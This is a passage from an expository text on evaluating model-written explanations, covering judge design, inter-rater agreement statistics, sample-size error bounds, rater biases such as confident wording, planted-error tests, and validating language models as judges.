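Studies typically use three judges. This reduces the influence of an unusually strict or lenient judge, and there is usually a majority. But three judges reading the same 200 explanations do as much work as one judge reading 600, and a larger sample is better for detecting rare errors. A reasonable compromise is to have several judges read part of the sample, to measure agreement, and one judge read each remaining explanation.

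Judges who know where an explanation came from may be rating their opinion of the source. Judges in the MentaLLaMA study learn from their guide that ChatGPT wrote the explanations, while those in the recommender study read anonymous reports in random order. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), each judge read one plan by a person and two by different models, rated them, and then guessed whether a person or a model had written each. If the guesses are no better than chance, knowledge of the source can't have affected the ratings much.

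Human-written texts also give the judges' scores a point of comparison. The earlier mental health study defined a score of 3 as approaching human performance, and Yang and colleagues concluded from the scores that ChatGPT could produce human-level explanations. But the judges rated only explanations from two models, so it is unknown how an expert's explanation would have scored.

Another choice is whether to show the judges the correct answer. It helps them notice when an explanation reaches the wrong conclusion, but an argument can look sounder when the reader already knows that its conclusion is right. A developer could avoid much of this problem by collecting one score before revealing the answer and another afterwards. The MentaLLaMA judges also received expert-written explanations as "the correct reference", which may have encouraged them to reward similarity to those explanations. It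 isn't clear how the judges used them, because there were only 350 expert explanations and the judges rated a random sample of 200 posts from 105,000. On average, fewer than one sampled post would have had its own expert explanation. The judges presumably compared most explanations with ones about other posts, unless the sample was less random than the paper suggests.

Judges can rate an explanation as a whole or piece by piece. In *TN-Eval*, therapists marked each sentence of a note as free of error, as a misinterpretation of the session, or as having come "out of nowhere". They assessed completeness separately, because this method can't detect what a note leaves out. Piecemeal judgments can also be used to calculate a step-error rate, which is the share of judged steps that contain a factual error, excluding any the judge marked as uncertain. If an explanation has ten steps and one is wrong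 and two are uncertain, the rate is one in eight, or 12.5%. This figure is easier to interpret than a rating of 2 out of 3, but it gives every step the same weight, even though a false premise can invalidate the steps that depend on it and a mistake in an aside may do no harm.

When a study compares several teachers, each judge can read explanations from all of them or from only one. If every judge reads all of them, a strict judge is equally strict with each teacher, but a mediocre explanation may seem better after a bad one. If each judge reads only one teacher's explanations, there is no such contrast, but the study needs many more judges to even out their differences in strictness. The data management study used a design between these two, in which each judge read texts from three sources, each about a different project. In the MentaLLaMA study, ChatGPT's explanations and the student's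 came from separate random samples, so part of the gap in professionality may be due to differences between the posts.

### How far the judges agree

Suppose two judges each decide whether 100 explanations are reliable, with these results:

| | Judge B: reliable | Judge B: not reliable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: reliable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge A: not reliable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

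They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But two people who called 90% of explanations reliable without reading any of them would also agree most of the time. Both would choose "reliable" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and "not reliable" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% altogether. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judges improved on chance, as a share of the largest improvement possible:

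κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each judge had called only 50 explanations reliable and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

The same 90% gives very different results, and the lower figure is informative for a developer who wants to find bad explanations. At least one judge objected to 15 of the explanations in the table, but both objected to only five of those, so which explanations count as unreliable depends heavily on who reads them.

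Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more judges. In the earlier mental health study, three judges rated explanations from ChatGPT and from InstructGPT-3, an older and smaller model.

| Model | At least two of three judges agree | Fluency | Reliability | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.6% | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 89.9% | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

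The judges reached a majority more often for ChatGPT, but their kappa for its overall quality was much lower. ChatGPT's scores probably clustered near the top of the scale, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Clustered scores can still produce a high kappa if the judges almost never differ, as seems to have happened with fluency. The majority figures are less impressive than they look, because three judges choosing among four scores at random would reach a majority 62.5% of the time.

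Yang and colleagues regard these results as proof that the ratings are of good quality, using a common convention in which a kappa of 0.21 or more counts as "fair" and 0.41 or more as "moderate". That conclusion seems generous for overall quality, the criterion most likely to be quoted. Their MentaLLaMA paper reports no agreement figures, so readers can't tell whether three judges who gave an average of 2.3 mostly agreed or differed widely.

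Averages across criteria can also hide problems. Lee and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.56 for the 100 rationales judged on eight criteria, which doesn't show whether the judges agreed as much about logic as about grammar. They then treated the majority verdicts as the truth and trained an automatic scorer on 90 of the rationales, so any confusion among the judges was passed on to the scorer. They kept the other ten rationales to test it.

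Both versions of kappa treat scores as unordered categories. A 2 against a 3 counts as a complete disagreement, just like a 0 against a 3, which wastes information on a scale like MentaLLaMA's. There are weighted forms of kappa that correct this, but many researchers use Krippendorff's alpha instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between judges on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement after randomly shuffling all the scores. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, for example, a 2 against a 3 counts as 1 and a 0 against a 3 counts as 9. Alpha works with any number of judges, even if some skip items, as often happens in large rating projects. For the yes-or-no judgments of the two judges above, alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

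None of these statistics measures validity, which is whether a rating captures the intended quality. Three judges who all believe that light things float would agree perfectly, but wrongly, about an explanation based on that rule.

### What a sample of 200 can certify

The MentaLLaMA judges read about one in every 500 explanations. Suppose they had found no serious errors. (The published averages don't reveal how many they found.) If a share p of all the explanations is seriously wrong, the chance that a random sample of 200 contains none of them is

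(1 − p)^200

The probability of a clean sample falls to 5% when the error rate p is about 0.015. A clean sample therefore rules out error rates above roughly 1.5% with 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out lower rates, so nearly 1,600 of the 105,000 explanations could still be seriously wrong. For any clean sample of reasonable size, dividing 3 by the number of items gives a quick estimate of this bound.

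Two serious errors in the sample would raise the bound to about 3.1%, or some 3,300 explanations. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a thousand is seriously wrong, the judges would have to read about 3,000 and find no serious errors. Whether 1.5% is acceptable depends on the purpose. Ho and colleagues' student models improved on date problems with a far higher share of faulty rationales, but a collection of explanations about suicide risk would be a poor gold standard if it contained over a thousand serious errors.

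The calculation also assumes that the judges notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the true error rate could be about 3% even when they find none in a sample of 200.

A result for the whole collection may not hold for its parts. More than half of the MentaLLaMA explanations concern one dataset of Reddit posts, while CLP, a smaller dataset on depression, supplies less than 1%. A simple random sample of 200 would contain about two explanations from CLP. If both were sound, the error rate for that dataset could still be as high as 78%. A developer who needs assurance about each dataset has to draw a large enough sample from each.

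A sample of 200 explanations is normal for the field. The median in the papers that Mei and colleagues examined was 170 items, and none of those papers used a power analysis, which calculates how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

### Reporting and repeating a study

Shimorina and Belz (2021) introduced a standard form for recording how people evaluated a system's output in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists twenty of the form's questions, including ones about the statistical power of the sample, the judges' background and training, and what they see as they rate. Researchers can answer most of these questions before the study begins, when they can still fix a weak design. Belz and Thomson (2024) revised the form in *HEDS 3.0* after using it in many experiments, mainly to make it clearer and the answers easier to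 compare.

*Evaluating NLG systems* (2023) recommends reporting enough detail for someone to repeat the study from the paper alone, and archiving the individual ratings as well as the averages. Readers can then calculate agreement between raters even if the original researchers did not.

Most papers fall well short of this. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details that a paper might report and expected about 15 or 16 to apply to most studies. The median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13. Fewer than half gave any agreement figure. These counts are generous because even a passing mention counted. Even careful authors make mistakes, as Mei and colleagues did in a model paragraph describing their own study. It gives kappa for their multiple-choice questions as 0.25 to 0.3, while their methods section gives it as about 0.5.

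A more demanding test is to repeat the ratings with new judges. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth round of a project in which research groups repeat one another's evaluations. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that identical experiments can produce different results because they sample different items or judges, so a different result doesn't necessarily mean that the original study was careless.

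One of these repetitions concerns explanations and is also a good example of reporting. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated part of a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checkers' verdicts. They published a completed datasheet and the judges' instructions, and described the judges' background and pay. For each of 40 claims, three judges saw the verdict and ranked three explanations by coverage, meaning how well they included the important points. One explanation came from human fact-checkers and was the gold reference. The other two came from models, one of which had learned to explain verdicts and predict them at the same time.

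| | Human explanation | Model trained on both tasks | Model trained to explain only | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, 2020 | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| Average rank, 2024 | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.03 | 0.35 |

A lower rank is better, and the order is the same in both years. Individual judgments agreed much less than the averages did. The alphas are low, and one of the three new judges preferred the explanations from the model trained on both tasks to the human ones. The ranks of individual explanations correlated at only 0.54 between the two studies. Three judges and 40 claims were apparently enough to order three sources, but a developer who uses ratings like these to decide which rationales to keep relies on verdicts about single explanations, and many of those would change with a different panel.

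## What human ratings can and cannot detect

Researchers can calculate agreement from the ratings alone, but to test validity they need independent knowledge of what the ratings should have been. They therefore often have to use agreement as a proxy for validity. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, treats high agreement as a sign of clear guidelines and reproducible judgments, but raters who share a bias can also agree on wrong ratings.

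Suppose a judge's rating of an explanation has three parts: its true quality q, a bias b that all the judges share, such as a liking for confident prose, and a personal error e that differs from judge to judge. The rating is q + b + e. If the parts vary independently, the correlation between two judges is

(V_q + V_b) / (V_q + V_b + V_e)

where each V is the variance of one part, or how much it differs between ratings. The correlation between true quality and the average rating of n judges is

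√( V_q / (V_q + V_b + V_e/n) )

When true quality and each judge's personal error both have a variance of 1 (V_q = V_e = 1) and the judges share no bias, two judges' ratings correlate at 0.50, and the average of three judges' ratings correlates with true quality at 0.87. If the judges also share a bias with a variance of 2, the correlation between two judges rises to 0.75, but the three-judge average's correlation with true quality falls to 0.55. Adding judges hardly helps, because averaging reduces only their personal errors, and even a thousand judges could not raise the correlation with true quality above 0.58.

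The second premise, that human ratings can establish that a teacher's explanations are correct and support their answers, therefore depends on whether raters share biases of this kind.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers evaluate summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and another gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Agreement on errors looked good, with AC1, a chance-corrected statistic, ranging from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer. But factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals did.

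Some of the texts were traps, written for a different request from the one on the screen. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the traps, even though the mismatch made them off topic without making them any less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced these judgments, although the crowdworkers did not mark the traps down for repetition, refusal or formatting. Such an influence is a problem for any study that has one judge score several criteria in one sitting, as the MentaLLaMA study did.

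In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Complicated language had no such effect on the crowdworkers' estimates.

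The crowdworkers misjudged the factual correctness of texts that sounded confident. Those texts were not rationales, but a rationale that argues for a label usually sounds confident too, so people probably misjudge rationales in the same way. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), fluency similarly swayed people evaluating model answers more than accuracy did. They also drifted from the assigned criteria towards a general sense of how informative an answer was.

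Hosking and colleagues did not test trained experts. The annotations they call "expert" are their own, made when they already knew the hypothesis, and they used them as the truth. The study therefore cannot show whether tone would also sway a specialist. A specialist recognizes many falsehoods immediately and has less need to rely on style, but that advantage may not extend far beyond the specialty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One accepted three of a model's criticisms of the same paper, commenting each time that they were no expert in the procedure but the critique "seems reasonable".

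### Arguments for and against

A rationale is an argument for one answer, so it matters how easily such arguments change people's minds. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. They kept the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer. People rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 judgments. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study of the same questions.

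| Change in average rating | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct answer | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social situations, wrong answer | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| Common sense, correct answer | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| Common sense, wrong answer | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

The arguments contained no new evidence. For example, one question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o argued against this answer by pointing out that people in many households share a bedroom, but nothing in the question suggests that this person does.

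Oddly, arguments for the correct answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say as much as the occasion requires and no more. If someone argues that an obvious thing is plausible, a listener may conclude that it is only plausible, and lower their rating from "very likely" to "likely". Some of the drop could also come from comparing these ratings with those from an earlier study, whose participants may have used the scale differently. But a general tendency towards lower scores would also have lowered the ratings of the wrong answers, and those went up.

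When each answer came with an argument in its favor, the gap in ratings between correct and wrong answers shrank from nearly two points to about one. People still preferred the correct answers on average, but they gave weight to arguments that provided little reason to choose one answer over another. If judges respond to rationales the same way, many will rate an explanation as supporting its label even when the label is wrong.

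These questions needed only common sense, which almost everyone has, so ignorance can't explain the result. The result also can't show how a physician would respond to an argument for the wrong diagnosis. A physician has firmer knowledge to check the argument against, but may also find the argument harder to dismiss if it cites a real symptom.

Showing judges arguments for and against an answer may help them avoid accepting wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), groups of 25 people decided whether a model's answers were correct. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it argued both for and against. Training rationales are mostly one-sided, so a developer could have judges read a counter-argument next to each. The table suggests a drawback, because showing both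 arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers by about 0.7 points and left those of wrong answers nearly unchanged.

### Which steps the model relied on

A reasoning trace looks like a record of how a model reached its answer, and judges may rate it as one. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones.

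Researchers collected 30 traces in which two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved easy school mathematics problems. To test whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model generate the later one again. They turned off random sampling, so any difference had to come from the deletion. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the new sentence meant something clearly different. Another language model compared the meanings, and the researchers found no mistakes in a sample of 200 of its judgments.

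Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. In one trace, about a man who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, the target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restated the problem, including the length of the sprint, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

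The participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Average accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9%, below chance, on Qwen3-32B's.

Agreement among the participants was also weak evidence that they were right. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them picked the same sentence, which would almost never happen if they were guessing, so they shared an idea of how the reasoning worked. That idea was usually wrong, since the most popular choice was correct on only 40% of those questions (the abstract gives 42%).

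This test was hard because a deletion counted if it changed the next thing the model wrote, even if the model would still have reached the same answer by a slightly different route. Someone could follow all the mathematics and still not see that "Hmm" mattered. People do better when the question is about the solution. For *GPO* (2025), a method of training models on the critical steps in their reasoning, 50 college students chose the most critical of four steps in each of five problems. Depending on the problem, 44% to 88% of them picked the step the method had identified. Five problems is a very small sample, and the other three options were random steps, which may have been easy to rule out.

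*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up essay, shows why a text can be necessary for a result without explaining it. A program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, might write 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 before it reaches 42. It needs all of those numbers to calculate 42, but they don't reveal the formula. If the program added ten to every number it wrote and subtracted ten whenever it read one, it would work just as well, but its notes would mislead anyone who took them literally.

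Readers here failed to detect faithfulness. Education in science or technology made no difference (28% correct, against 30% for other participants), and neither did taking longer over a question. Nobody tested researchers who study the inner workings of language models, and they might do somewhat better. But there is little reason to expect medical or legal training to help an expert tell what made a model write a sentence. A developer would do best to leave faithfulness off the rating form and test it by intervening on the model, as Levy and colleagues did.

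### Explanations that help a reader

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured usefulness directly. Crowdworkers answered a question, read a model's rationale for its own answer, and answered again. Five people did this for each question, and the majority answer counted. A rationale was "useful" if the answer changed from wrong to right, "not useful" if the final answer was wrong, and "unsure" if the answer was right both times, because the rationale may have contributed nothing.

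| Questions | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that take several steps | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| OBQA, elementary science | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |

The low usefulness figures slightly understate how much the rationales helped, because a rationale could not count as useful when people already knew the answer. With the rationales, people corrected at least a third of the StrategyQA questions they had first got wrong, and at least a fifth of the OBQA questions. The models, GPT-3 and two versions of T5, were also weak by current standards. They answered only 56% to 67% of the questions correctly, so many rationales supported the wrong answer. Rationales from a modern teacher model would mislead people much less often.

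Joshi and colleagues found that measures people use as substitutes for a rationale's usefulness predict it poorly. They first scored each rationale automatically for its similarity to the dataset's gold rationale. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1, the relation between similarity and usefulness was 0.04 for StrategyQA and 0.06 for OBQA. They also had people assess eight properties, including grammar, factual validity and whether the rationale supported its label, but no single property or pair of properties was enough to predict whether a rationale would help. Judges who rate explanations on such criteria can therefore miss usefulness, even if every rating is accurate.

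The readers were laypeople, and an explanation that helps them may be useless to an expert, or the reverse. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' lists of possible diagnoses improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. An expert's opinion is therefore poor evidence of what would help a beginner, and the student model may be meant for beginners.

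A rationale can also be useful without being true. Joshi and colleagues give an example of a useful rationale for the question of whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. According to the rationale, the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s and Capone was born in 1888. The movement belongs to the 1920s, more than two centuries later, but readers still reached the right answer using the rationale.

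### Measuring performance instead of impressions

Human judges can still be useful. Most of the failures above occurred when people gave their impression of a text they had no way to check. Defenders of human evaluation can reply that better tasks produce better evidence, and several tasks give results that someone can mark as right or wrong.

| What the judge does | What it tests | What can slip through |
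|---|---|---|
| Answers a question before and after reading the explanation | Usefulness to that reader | False statements that lead to the right answer |
| Reads the explanation with the answer removed, and infers the answer | Support for the label | A good argument for a wrong label |
| Checks each claim against a source | Factual correctness | Missing steps |
| Looks for errors, some of which the researchers planted | How many errors the judge catches | Real errors that are harder to notice than the planted ones |

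People can score higher the second time they answer a question, even without an explanation, because they have had more time to think. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* acknowledges a weakness of this kind. Its 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day, first alone and then with a model's help. Adding a second group that answers twice without help would separate the effect of the model's help from that of extra time. Joshi and colleagues also used new questions to test whether readers had learned anything from a rationale. For example, after a rationale about whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, they could ask whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Useful rationales helped people answer such questions, and unhelpful ones could lead them to wrong answers.

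Another solution is to give different people different explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups and had each radiologist diagnose 20 cases. One group worked without help. The other three received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

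Spitzer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning, which they think helped radiologists notice when GPT-4 was wrong. Their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. That is far less often than the group shown five possible diagnoses, but about as often as the group shown little more than the diagnosis, which followed wrong diagnoses 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%).

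When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was incorrect. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and accepted a diagnosis they knew was right. Either way, a developer who wants to check explanations can learn almost nothing from these diagnoses about whether an explanation was true. Measuring people's performance on a task tests an explanation only for the quality that the task depends on.

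Asking people to infer the answer from an explanation is a good way to find vacuous or muddled explanations, but it also can't show whether the answer is correct. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of models that grade other models' output, had people read 75 rationales by human graders, and they recovered the grader's verdict from 99% of them. In an automatic version of the test, when a model's verdict was wrong, 65.8% of its rationales still pointed to that verdict. A developer who uses this test must also check the label independently.

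Checking claims one at a time takes the most work but gives the most direct evidence of factual correctness. Software can do some of this work. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) splits each reasoning step into single claims, searches the web for evidence, and sorts what it finds into support, refutation and irrelevant material, which a person can then review. The tool also flags a step as false if it finds no sources or conflicting ones, so that it misses as few errors as possible. That is sensible for a first pass, but a step-error rate calculated from those flags would be too high unless a person first moved the doubtful steps to the uncertain category.

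### What experts catch

Planting errors is the best way to test the judges themselves, because the researchers know what there is to find. Most recent tests with experts come from medicine, and the results are rather discouraging.

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians review 18 AI-written draft replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each reply before sending it. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, as Epocrates reports, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct errors adequately. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe, so the results of a study that asked only for that opinion would have been reassuring.

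People trained in the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% of them did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points.

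Experience reduces the effect of a wrong suggestion but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms next to suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came without any argument, so seeing a proposed answer can be enough to mislead an expert. Judges of explanations should therefore record their own answer before they see the model's.

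These physicians were all trying to treat patients, and a judge whose only job is to find errors should do better. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) came closer to testing such a judge. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored them on ten criteria. They then saw a model's scores and reasons, with a warning that the model could be wrong, and rated how far they agreed. The researchers had changed 26 of the model's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. In a random pair of one changed and one sound score, the experts agreed less with the changed score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

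That is useful but far from dependable, and the conditions made errors easier to spot. The experts had already formed their own opinions, and the researchers had excluded eight other altered scores because experts disagreed about the criterion or would have needed outside knowledge to spot the error. Explanations written for a training set often require outside knowledge.

Judges can detect errors much better when they can see or remember the source. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to notice, because the reviewer has to recognize that something is absent. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted omissions, contradictions and invented facts in chains of reasoning, and found that omissions were the hardest for both people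 and models to detect. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. An expert could miss fewer omissions by listing the necessary steps before reading the explanation and then checking it against the list.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter just as much, since a judge who objects to everything will catch every planted error. A developer who knows both rates can correct the results of an ordinary rating study. Let s be the share of planted errors that the judges catch, f the share of sound explanations they wrongly flag, and m the share they flag in the real sample. The estimated share of faulty explanations is then

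p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Suppose judges flag 10% of a teacher's explanations. If they catch 40% of planted errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound explanations, the estimated share of the teacher's explanations that contain errors is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05), or about 14%.

This correction is accurate only if raters catch planted errors about as often as natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), raters examined 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into research papers and found that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. Such errors are easier to notice than the ones a fluent teacher makes unprompted. If the judges in the example caught only 20% of the teacher's natural errors, the same 10% flag rate would mean that a third of the explanations are faulty.

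## Language models as judges of explanations

People rated only 200 of the 105,000 explanations in MentaLLaMA's training data. Rating them all would have been expensive. Annotators for the benchmark *PRIMEAPE* earned about $25 an hour and took an average of 12 minutes to compare two texts on five criteria and write down their reasons. At that pace and pay, 105,000 explanations would take 21,000 hours and cost more than half a million dollars.

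Developers therefore often use another language model to rate the explanations. They put the question, the explanation and the rating criteria into a prompt and ask for a score, sometimes with reasons. The model can read an entire training set, but developers need to check its scores, usually by having people rate a sample of the same explanations.

### When a model may replace a person

The obvious measure of a model judge, how often it agrees with the majority of human raters, is hard to interpret without a human baseline. A model that agrees on 70% of the items may be doing better than a typical human rater, who might manage only 65%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the model with individual people. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

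Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have rated the same explanations. The test first sets Anna's ratings aside and uses Ben's and Carla's as the standard. ρ_model is the share of items on which the model matches that standard at least as well as Anna does, and ρ_Anna is the share on which she matches it at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. A t-test then checks whether

ρ_model > ρ_Anna − ε

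The margin ε favors the model because it costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The test repeats the comparison for Ben and Carla, corrects for running several tests at once, and passes the model if it beats at least half of the raters.

The choice of margin can change the result. Suppose the model does better than Anna on 25 of 100 items, worse on 25 and equally well on 50, so the two are equally good overall. The model beats her with the margin for experts (p ≈ 0.003) but not with the margin for crowdworkers (p ≈ 0.08), where the developer would need more items to show that the model is good enough.

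Calderon and colleagues tested six models, now outdated, on ten datasets and found that the results depended on the criterion. When rating pictures of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed the test for color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When rating summaries, most passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency, which here means factual agreement with the source. A developer should therefore test a judge separately on each criterion.

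A judge can pass the test and still give wrong ratings. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical ratings, the best possible judge by their measure is one that always gives the raters' majority answer. If the raters overlook factual errors in confident prose, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, a model will pass if it overlooks the same errors and may fail if it catches them.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that works even if different people rated different items. It replaces one of three human ratings per item with the model's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. To pass, by default, the model may increase disagreement by at most a tenth, so a human alpha of 0.60 may fall to 0.56. Across 20 datasets, current and older models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%), or 95 (47.3%) with the best prompt for each.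 Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness.

One of the datasets also had known correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the test is unreliable when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

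### Two studies of legal reasoning

Human agreement was well below that in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* by Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026). They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases at the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason about whether a state had violated the right to freedom of expression. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the court's and rated each of four legal steps for comprehensiveness from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed the same task.

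| Comprehensiveness | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the three students (alpha) | 0.09 |
| Agreement among the three models (alpha) | 0.41 |
| Correlation with the students' average: GPT-5.5 | 0.33 |
| Correlation with the students' average: DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24 |
| Correlation with the students' average: Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.16 |

Raina and colleagues conclude that the models were consistent with a pattern they share, not with human judgment. That may be right, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and alpha was low largely because nearly all the ratings were high. Their average was also an unreliable standard for judging the models. If two raters' scores correlate at about 0.09 and they share no bias, even a judge who knew the true quality of every step would correlate with the average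 of three raters at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable by comparison, though the 0.48 is a rough figure because alpha is not quite a correlation.

The models' higher agreement did not extend to conciseness, where their alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11, because DeepSeek was lenient and Claude strict. The students saw the most serious problems in the last step, which weighs whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society, while the models often gave their lowest scores to the step before it.

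*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), an earlier study of the same court, compared three open-weight models with a legal expert as judges of rationales. Another expert and two automatic methods chose passages from the facts of ten cases to serve as the rationales, giving 30 documents in total. The first expert decided whether the passages in each document supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to reach it.

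The best result was a kappa of 0.40, for Llama 3.1 70B on sufficiency. Because there were so few documents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.05 (almost no agreement beyond chance) to 0.71 (rather good agreement). Gemma 2 scored −0.03 on sufficiency and −0.23 on support. Showing Llama examples of the expert's assessments lowered its scores on both criteria.

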